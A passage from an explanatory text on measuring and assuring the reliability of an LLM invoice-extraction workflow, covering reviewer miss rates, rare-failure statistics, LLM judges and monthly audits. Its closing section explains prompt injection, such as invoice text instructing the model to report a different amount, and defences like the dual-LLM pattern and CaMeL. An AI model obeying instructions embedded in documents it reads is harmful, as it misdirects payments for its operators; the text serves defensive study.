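People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student, as expected when each voter misses more than half of the cancerous cells.

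The clerks would face a more extreme version of this. Of the 5,620 invoices that the threshold sends them, only 70 are misread, or about one in 80. Comparing two amounts is easier than classifying cells, but few people stay alert through 80 records to find one mistake.

There is better evidence on how accurately a person extracts the data without a draft. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with three small language models on 49 ultrasound reports, each with 185 fields. The assistant got 98.4% of fields right, or about 3 wrong per report, while the best model got 86.0% right, or about 26 wrong per report.

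They also made different kinds of mistakes. The assistant usually understood the report but broke the data-entry rules, for example by failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields. The model did best on dates and numbers, and worst on fields that required interpreting negation or clinical terms. The scores by type of field are inconsistent with the overall 86.0%, so only their order is useful. Li and colleagues suggest having software check the mechanical fields and sending the others to a person.

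They also warn that a reviewer used to occasional mistakes might overlook the few reports where the best model got more than a third of the fields wrong. The study didn't test whether this happens, because the assistant worked from the original reports and never reviewed the model's output.

None of these studies gives a miss rate for clerks checking invoices, so the next table uses invented rates. The rate is set at only 5% for misreadings flagged by a failed check, because the check shows the clerk where to look. For misreadings flagged only by the threshold, it is set at 50%, which is about the students' rate.

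| Source | Number per month | Missed by clerks | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreadings flagged by a check | 1,880 | 5% | 94 |
| Misreadings flagged only by the threshold | 70 | 50% | 35 |
| Misreadings that nobody reviews | 50 | | 50 |
| Rule defects | 5 | | 5 |
| Total | | | 184 |

The largest group of wrong payments comes from records that the checks had correctly flagged. If clerks missed the errors in two thirds of these records, as the physicians did with drafted messages, about 1,250 would end in wrong payments. The company should therefore measure how often its clerks miss errors in flagged records before it pays for another check.

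The table also shows that there would be 219 wrong payments without the threshold, and that 187 hours of a clerk's work prevent 35 of them. At €200 each, that saves €7,000, or about €37 per hour, which may not cover the clerk's wages.

The company could improve this by mixing invoices with known errors into the queue and telling clerks afterwards whether they had found them. Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real cases. People missed fewer of them when half of the practice images, on which they got feedback, showed cancerous cells than when 20% did, but they also raised more false alarms. The company could also use the share of known errors that clerks miss to estimate how often they miss real ones.

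The workflow can also hide the model's value until the clerk has entered one, then have code compare the two. This removes the suggestion that causes automation bias, but it takes longer than glancing at a completed record, so it may make sense only for large payments.

### Misreadings that nobody reviews

The clerks can't correct the 50 misreadings that score above the threshold, however careful they are. The missed €200 credit could easily be one of them, because the model copies a clearly printed total from the first page. It gives every digit a high probability and may return the same amount on every run. The amount also matches the scanned text and appears where this supplier's totals usually do. If the second model misses the credit too, even a combined score won't indicate a problem.

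A model that looks specifically for mistakes is also weak at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues gave language models transcripts of medical consultations along with pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error. They measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the question or taking a vote didn't make the models useful for finding omissions.

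The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions. For invoices, the second model could list every amount in the document and check that the record accounts for each. The €200 credit would then have no match in the record.

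The company could also have people review some of the invoices that nothing has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food benefits in the United States, assuming that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they receive. When the AI system flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect and reviewers examined only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the error target. When the system flagged every detectable error, the number rose to 21. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases to the 60% system raised it to 25. Because the success rates are assumed, these results show how the AI system and reviewers interact but don't measure how well real reviewers perform.

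Ordinary review prevents many errors only if errors are fairly common. Among the invoice company's 92,000 accepted records, one in 1,840 is misread. Checking a random 1% of them would take clerks about 31 hours a month and turn up a confident misreading about once every two months. This would prevent almost no wrong payments, but it is the only part of the clerks' work that can show how many misreadings the scores and checks have missed.

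## How much testing does a low failure rate need?

A random review of unflagged invoices can show how many misreadings get through, but only if the sample is large enough. In the last example, 1 in 1,840 accepted records contained a misreading. A sample of 1,000 would contain no misreadings more than half the time, and such a result would do little to distinguish this workflow from one with a tenth of the error rate.

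### The rule of three

Suppose that a workflow fails on a share p of its invoices, and clerks check n invoices drawn independently from those in use. The probability that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a test without failures, set this probability to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: n independent tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. This is consistent with the 299 error-free fields needed earlier for a limit of 1%. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

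Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this size would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. Higher confidence takes more tests. By the same calculation, 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a consistent range of 10,000 to 100,000 tests for a nuclear protection system.

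A workflow's true failure rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 invoices without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Most tests of a language model will find some failures. The *exact binomial interval* then gives a range for p. If k of n invoices fail, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

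Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to k.

The lower end of the interval is the failure rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% probability. If clerks find 10 errors in 5,000 invoices, the observed rate is 0.2% and the interval runs from 0.10% to 0.37%.

The next table shows how many invoices the company would need for a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

| Failures found | Invoices needed |
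|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it planned for 30,000 invoices and extended the test whenever a failure turned up, a bad workflow would get several chances to pass.

### Invoices that share a template

The calculation assumes independent draws. Suppose the company instead picks 600 invoice templates and checks 50 invoices from each, and the model reads all 30,000 correctly. If the model can read one invoice from a template, it can probably read the other 49, so this test provides much less evidence than 30,000 independent draws would.

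The formula for averaging correlated answers from several models also applies here. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same template, 50 invoices are worth

50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 1.96 independent ones.

The whole test has an effective sample size of 600 × 1.96, or about 1,180. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 0.26%, roughly 25 times the 0.01% that the company hoped to show.

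Counting templates gives almost the same answer. If 600 templates produce no misreadings, the rule of three implies that fewer than 0.5% of templates cause them. If each of those templates causes misreadings on half of its invoices, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, at most 0.25% of invoices are misread. If each causes misreadings on all of its invoices, the limit is 0.5%. The result depends on how errors cluster, so the effective sample size is only an approximation.

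Drawing invoices at random from the whole month's post solves the problem for that month. Next year's failure rate also depends on templates that the company hasn't received yet, so to estimate it, the number of different templates tested matters more than the number of invoices.

When a grouped sample does contain errors, a *cluster bootstrap* can produce an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares peer reviews of 82 scientific papers, uses this method. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated their result from all the comparisons in those papers, and repeated this 10,000 times. The company could do the same by redrawing whole templates. The method wouldn't help with a test that found no errors, because every redrawn sample would also contain none.

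### Testing each layer separately

A test that counts only the workflow's final errors wastes much of the information it collects. If the two checks are independent, a misreading gets past both on 0.04% of invoices, so clerks who check 5,000 invoices can expect to find only two such errors. But those invoices also contain about 100 misreadings. If the company runs both checks on all 100, the fixed rules will miss about 20 and the second model about 10. These counts are large enough for rough estimates of how often the first model misreads an invoice and how often each check misses a misreading. If the checks are independent, multiplying the three rates gives the workflow's failure rate, 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

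That multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent. Otherwise, the company needs to measure the second model's miss rate on actual misreadings, and it has only 20 of them. If the second model misses 6, the observed rate is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%.

To estimate a rate of 30% to within five percentage points, the company would need about 320 misreadings that the fixed rules missed. These occur on 0.4% of invoices, so it would have to check about 80,000. A sample that large would also contain almost 100 misreadings that got past both checks, which is enough to measure the final rate directly, so estimating the 30% rate separately would save no checking.

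Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same argument about separately written versions of a program. Measuring how strongly the versions' failures depend on each other means observing the running system, which brings back the original problem of testing the system as a whole. Low dependence in earlier projects does not guarantee low dependence in a new system.

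The company could save time by testing the second model on old misreadings that got past the fixed rules. But it only knows about the ones that a supplier, a clerk or an auditor noticed. The test would leave out the misreadings that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for a second model to catch.

### Checking more of the hard invoices

*Stratified sampling* saves work without assuming independence. The company divides its invoices into types, chooses how many of each type to check, and weights the results by each type's share of incoming invoices, as it would if the mix of invoices changed.

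Take the earlier example in which 5% of invoices are hard and the model misreads 38.1% of those, compared with 0.1% of the easy ones. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 hard invoices. The company checks 500 of each type instead and finds 1 misreading among the easy ones and 190 among the hard ones. Its estimate is

0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%.

Without the weights, the estimate would have been 191/1,000, or 19.1%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.17 percentage points for the weighted sample and 0.44 for the random sample. The company would need about 6,600 randomly chosen invoices to match the weighted sample's precision.

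This requires software that can sort invoices before anyone checks them, for example by blur or number of pages. It also works less well for showing that errors are extremely rare. Even if all 500 easy invoices had been right, the error rate on easy invoices, which make up 95% of the post, could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. Extra checks on hard invoices cannot rule out errors among those the company believes are easy.

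### Using what the company already believes

The company may already have results from the previous model or from a trial at another office. *Bayesian inference* represents this knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can defend every detail of a complete prior, and an arbitrary choice can make the conclusion too optimistic.

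With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the company states only the beliefs it can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues propose this method for neural networks and list beliefs that evidence from development might support, such as an upper limit on the average failure rate or a stated confidence that the rate is below some value.

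Suppose that the company wants to show a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Before testing, all it can defend is a 50% confidence that the rate is at most 0.05%. The worst prior puts that 50% at exactly 0.05%, the highest value the belief allows. It puts the other 50% just above 0.1%, where an unacceptable workflow has the best chance of passing. After n invoices without a failure, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is at least

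0.5 × 0.9995ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.9995ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ).

After 3,000 invoices, the company's confidence is 82%. It reaches 95% after about 5,900, almost twice as many as the rule of three requires. If the company could justify a starting confidence of 90% instead of 50%, about 1,500 invoices would be enough to reach 95%, so its starting confidence needs as much scrutiny as the test.

With these beliefs, a single failure would reduce the confidence to zero, because the worst prior would then put the favourable 50% on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. To avoid this, the company would also have to justify a lower limit on the failure rate, for example that no available model misreads fewer than 1 in 100,000 invoices.

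Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how likely the software is to handle the next m inputs without a failure. With a uniform prior, which spreads its probability evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, the answer after k successes and no failures is

(k + 1) / (k + m + 1).

Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, software must handle 4,602 inputs without a failure to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46. The uniform prior gives certain probabilities that the rate is below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 inputs, about ten times as many. If one failure occurs during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the worst one.

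These numbers illustrate the method and are not a general requirement. Both calculations start from very pessimistic assumptions, because a uniform prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The comparison still shows how much the exact shape of a prior can affect a result, even when nobody has evidence for that shape.

### When success stops being reassuring

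Salako and Zhao apply the same approach to doubts about independence. In their model, software fails on any one test with probability x, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the software passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x. Software that fails on 1 input in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests.

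They took three priors with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and added a 5% chance that successive test results were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000 rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. It would have risen towards certainty if they had assumed the results were independent.

Suppose a workflow fails on 1 invoice in 20,000 and its failures are independent. It has less than a 1% chance of processing 100,000 invoices without a failure. A worse workflow whose tests always succeed or fail together would almost certainly do so. After such a long run without a failure, the better explanation is therefore that the tests could never have revealed a problem. Salako and Zhao mention two ways this could happen. The tests may be too easy, or whoever judges the results may be overlooking failures.

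The fall towards zero depends on assigning the doubt in the worst possible way and on a prior that gives no probability to perfect software. Early results reportedly agree much better when perfection is a real possibility, but it would be hard to argue that it is for a language model reading scanned invoices.

Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for some failures in a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They found that a test without failures can sometimes inspire less confidence than one with a few. A likely reason is that an isolated failure shows that the tests can detect failures and that failures don't always occur together. They also warn that if the assessor isn't confident enough beforehand, testing is futile because even favourable results will eventually lower their confidence. Mixing in invoices with known errors, as suggested for the clerks'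 queue, would address some of these doubts.

### Rates too low to test

For the most critical systems, no feasible amount of testing is enough. Littlewood and Strigini considered passenger aircraft, which are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if an observer starts with no information about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%. A 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

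Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the need for long testing. In data from a command and control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The rarer ones that remain take longer to find, and fixing each one lowers the failure rate less. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable could make up for limited testing, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on that belief, which would need solid evidence of its own.

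Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Combining several versions of the software would not solve the problem, because no experiment could show that they fail independently at such low rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

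Butler and Finelli say that even extreme reliability claims can be tested if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their 1.14 million years of testing falls to 16 days. An invoice workflow has some of this advantage, since computers can read stored invoices much faster than new ones arrive. But they point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct, and the company doesn't have time to check enough of them.

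If each invoice takes two minutes to check, supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 1,000 hours. Supporting a claim of 1 in a million takes 100,000 hours and 30 months' worth of invoices. Patel and colleagues claimed 3.4 errors per million for their voting system, which would take about 880,000 independent steps without an error to support.

### When a model marks the answers

The company could reduce the clerks' work by having another model, a *judge*, decide which readings are wrong. The judge makes mistakes too, so its count needs a correction. Its *sensitivity* is the share of misreadings that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct readings that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, from the two ways a reading can be flagged:

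share flagged = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Here θ is the true misreading rate. Solving for it gives

θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 3% of readings, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. Then θ is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. But if the company measured that sensitivity on randomly planted errors, and the judge catches only half of the real ones because it tends to make the same mistakes as the reading model, the true rate is 0.02/0.49, or about 4.1%. The judge's output is the same in both cases, so only human checks on real misreadings can distinguish between them.

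Published work can depend on the same assumption. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a model judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, though the calibration set contained no pairs of that kind. They describe extending the correction to them as plausible but untested.

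*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero and small errors in either measure have a large effect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting which cases go into the calibration set so that a limited amount of human checking produces a shorter final interval.

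At low error rates, false alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose 0.12% of records are wrong and the judge is as good as before. It flags about 1.1% of records, and nearly all the flagged records are correct. If the company tested the judge on 1,000 correct records and it wrongly flagged 10, the exact interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, the corrected error rate runs from below zero to 0.8%.

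The company can avoid this by having clerks check every flagged record. In 100,000 records, about 1,095 would be flagged, and 96 of those would be real misreadings. Dividing 96 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of 120 misreadings in total, which doesn't depend on the specificity. The checking would take about 37 hours. The estimate would still be too low if the company overestimated the sensitivity.

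No correction works if the judge's verdicts are never included in the count. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated release check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. By the rule of three, a check that catches none of 23 defects probably catches fewer than 13% of defects overall. When the check flags nothing, the correction can't show whether the agent is perfect or the check detects nothing.

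Part of the cause was that nobody had connected the release check to the judge model's scores. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. Zhang and colleagues studied a single system from their own company, so the 13% is not an estimate for judges in general. A company that relies on a judge should at least send it some known misreadings and confirm that they appear in the final count.

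*Prediction-powered inference* combines human and model judgements without assuming fixed error rates for the judge. Clerks check a random sample of the readings, and the judge marks both that sample and all the rest. One version gives

θ = clerks' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose clerks find misreadings in 2.5% of 2,000 invoices. The judge flags 3.2% of the same invoices but 3.0% of the month's others, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average. Software chooses the weight λ (unrelated to the λ in Salako and Zhao's model) that makes the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 0.67, the estimate is 2.5% − 0.67 × 0.2%, or about 2.4%.

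If the judge caught 80% of the misreadings, this method would need roughly half as many human checks as a sample checked by clerks alone. If it caught only half of them, the method would need about a third fewer checks than clerks alone. A poor judge makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, as long as the clerks' sample is random and their labels are right.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose another method for cases with very few human labels. They estimate the judge's error rates together with the failure rate, but restrict the error rates to a range that the labelled sample supports. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. In their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't divide the data into types, and dividing the data by the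 judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

### How long an estimate lasts

An estimated failure rate applies to the version of the workflow and the mix of invoices that were tested. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual assumption of independent tests with a constant failure rate requires that neither the system nor its environment changes. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists version drift and changing inputs among the failure modes of deployed systems, and cites evidence that changing the model version or settings can disrupt previously stable behaviour.

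A correction can make things worse. If a programmer tells the model to subtract credits, it may subtract one that the supplier has already deducted. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix could do, and that confidence in a fix comes only from running the changed software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

| Change | What the company must measure again |
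|---|---|
| New reading model or prompt | The misreading rate, the miss rates of the checks and the judge's sensitivity |
| New scanning software | The same, especially for poor scans |
| New second model | Its conditional miss rate |
| New supplier or template | The misreading rate on those invoices |
| Different mix of familiar invoices | Only the weights of the types |

The judge's sensitivity, the share of errors it catches, may change when the reading model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a calibration for one model can be used for another only if the judge's error rates stay the same. A new reading model may make fewer of the errors the judge catches but just as many of those the judge misses because it makes them too, which would lower the judge's sensitivity.

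Comparing two versions takes less work than measuring each one separately. The company can run both on the same 5,000 invoices and have clerks check only those where the records differ, since identical records are either both right or both wrong. Suppose only the old version is right on 40 invoices, and only the new version is right on 60. The new version made 20 fewer errors, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

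New suppliers need separate attention because they start with no record. If the first 50 invoices in a new template are all read correctly, the misreading rate on that template could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. If many such templates arrive at once, the overall rate can rise without any change to the software, as in the earlier example of a takeover.

### A monthly audit

Some changes happen without the company knowing, so it also needs a regular audit. In the example with clerks and a threshold, 184 of 100,000 invoices a month ended in a wrong payment, or roughly 0.2%. At that rate, an auditor who checks 5,000 random invoices each month would find 10 errors on average, but chance alone will often produce 7 or 13.

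The company therefore sets an alarm at 17 errors a month. If the error rate is still 0.2%, the alarm goes off in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the rate has doubled, the expected number of errors is 20, and the alarm goes off in about 78% of months. The chance of missing a doubling two months in a row is about 5%. At two minutes per invoice, the audit takes 167 hours a month, about one full-time job.

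The table shows what the company would gain or lose with a different sample size.

| Invoices checked | Alarm at | False alarms | Doublings caught in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 errors | 2% of months | 21% |
| 5,000 | 17 errors | 3% of months | 78% |
| 10,000 | 30 errors | 2% of months | 96% |

An alarm based only on the total can easily miss a problem with a single supplier. Suppose a supplier changes its template and the model misreads all 50 of its invoices that month. The audit would include two or three of them on average, and the alarm would go off only about 13% of the time. But two or three errors from the same small supplier would stand out to an auditor who recorded which supplier each error came from.

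## What if someone writes the input to cause a failure?

The company's failure rates describe invoices from people who only want to be paid. Each rate is an average over the operational profile, the mix of inputs the workflow receives in use, and a hostile sender can choose that mix. In an earlier example, the model misread 1.99% of invoices overall, but there was a particular 1% that it misread on every run. A sender who knew what those invoices had in common could send only invoices like them, and the failure rate on that sender's invoices would be 100%.

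Someone can cause a failure without writing anything false. Suppose a supplier notices that the company never deducts credits listed on the second page of an invoice. If the supplier then lists every credit there, the company will overpay every invoice that includes a credit, even though the invoices are accurate.

An attacker may need many attempts to find such a weakness. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

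Failed attempts might reveal the sender. If each one went to a clerk, who blocked the sender after the tenth, the chance of at least one success would be just under 10% at 1% per attempt. But the workflow might read a failed attempt correctly and pay it like any other invoice, without alerting a clerk. Once a text has worked, the sender can use it again, and its success rate may then be far above 1%. A test of 30,000 ordinary invoices without a failure is almost no evidence about this risk, because the test probably contained no such text.

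### Instructions inside a document

A hostile sender can also put instructions to the model in the input. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) defines *prompt injection* as a model obeying text that it should only read. For example, an invoice might include an instruction to report a different amount.

The name comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so the visitor can add commands of their own. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice as a single sequence of tokens, with no reliable boundary between them. For this reason, an expert quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection as they can SQL injection.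 (The NCSC is Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.)

Plain fraud is a different problem from prompt injection. If a fraudster bills the company for goods that nobody ordered, the model can read the invoice correctly, a second reader will agree with it, and a search will find every value on the page. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) excludes false content from its definition of prompt injection because the model still does the task it was given.

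| Hostile invoice | Reading | What could prevent the wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| A true credit, placed where the model overlooks it | Wrong | A better reader, or the company's record of returns |
| Text that tells the model to report another amount | Wrong | A comparison or limit that doesn't rely on the reading |
| A bill for goods that nobody ordered | Correct | A comparison with orders and deliveries |

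### One text against several checks

Suppose a hostile text has a 1% chance of deceiving the reading step and a 10% chance of getting past the second model. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000. Multiplying is unsafe even for honest invoices, because some are hard for both models. A hostile sender also selects texts by whether they get through the whole workflow. Even if 1 in 1,000 were right for each new text, someone who tried 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked, and could then keep using it.

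If a sender writes text that every model misreads, the effect in the fault tree is the same as damage to the scanned text. The text causes both the misreading and the second model's miss, so only the fixed rules can stop the payment. The rules miss 20% of ordinary misreadings, but that rate doesn't apply here, because a sender who can guess the supplier's usual range can choose an amount inside it, and the rules will then miss the error every time.

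The company could add a model that looks for injections. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says such detectors make attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive the detector too, but cannot guarantee to stop every attack. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a 99% detection rate is "a failing grade" in security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published defences, including twelve in a single study cited in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026).

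### Recognising the input before acting on it

In *language-theoretic security*, an older approach to hostile input, the designer writes an exact grammar for valid input, as simple as the job allows. A small program called a parser checks the whole input against the grammar before any other code acts on it, and rejects whatever doesn't fit.

The order of checking and acting matters because many programs check their input piece by piece while using it. By the time such a program reaches an invalid part, it may have acted on the parts before it. The simplicity of the input format matters too, because if a format is as expressive as a programming language, processing a file amounts to running a program that the sender wrote, and there is no general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

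Replacing the parser with a language model departs from this principle. The model accepts any text, and no grammar separates the invoices it will read correctly from those that will change its behaviour. The schema check runs after the model, so it fully validates the record the model produces, but not the invoice itself. This protects the payment code from malformed data but can't protect the reading step, because the model has already processed the sender's text by then.

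The company could restore the principle for some of its post by asking large suppliers for electronic invoices in a fixed format, which ordinary code can parse. Those invoices would no longer need a language model, so prompt injection couldn't affect how the workflow reads them, though they could still be fraudulent.

### Separating reading from acting

Most companies will still receive letters and PDFs, so the next best thing is to restrict what a deceived model can do. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design for personal assistants with three parts:

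- A *privileged model* receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never sees untrusted text.
- A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text, but cannot take any action.
- A *controller*, which is ordinary code, carries out the actions and stores the results.

If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email and gives the privileged model only a label, such as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model handles only the labels and never sees the email's text. It can see the quarantined model's output only if code can verify it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

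Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

The invoice workflow already resembles this design. Its reading step has no tools, like the quarantined model, and its payment code acts as the controller. It doesn't need a privileged model, because programmers decided the sequence of actions before any invoice arrived.

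Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise the idea. Once a model has taken in untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can do only what the developers foresaw |
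| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | The text can still change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A hostile document can falsify its own answer |
| Dual model | Willison's design | The quarantined model's output can still be false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, which then runs on the untrusted data | The data can still be false |
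| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take account of what was removed |

The paper supports these designs with reasoning and ten case studies rather than measured attack rates. It describes general-purpose assistants as unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommends building systems for specific tasks.

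In one example, an assistant has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still cause a wrong answer, but at worst it gets itself included in the email. Its author could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice, so the prompt injection does no more harm than fraud would.

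### Tracking where a value came from

A fixed sequence of actions can still do harm if an attacker controls a value in it. Willison (2025) describes an example from Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but hostile text in the notes makes it return a different one. The assistant follows the planned steps exactly but sends the document to the wrong person. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also distinguishes protecting the choice of actions from protecting the data. An invoice workflow has the same weakness if it pays whatever account number the model returns.

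CaMeL addresses this in three steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value. An address extracted from the notes carries a label that shows it came from there.
3. Before each action, the interpreter applies rules to these labels. It might allow an email only to a trusted address, for example, and otherwise ask the user.

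These rules are ordinary code, so instructions in hostile text can't override them. But somebody has to write and maintain them, and users who receive too many approval requests may start to accept them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites, from another source, a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email and banking with planted injections. Newer tests give a better estimate of how much the rules reduce task completion.

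*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one model-based assistant delegates work to others. It used a version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks for each model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each assistant | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
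| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the handover between assistants. One assistant included untrusted text in a message, and the next treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. The extended version sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool.

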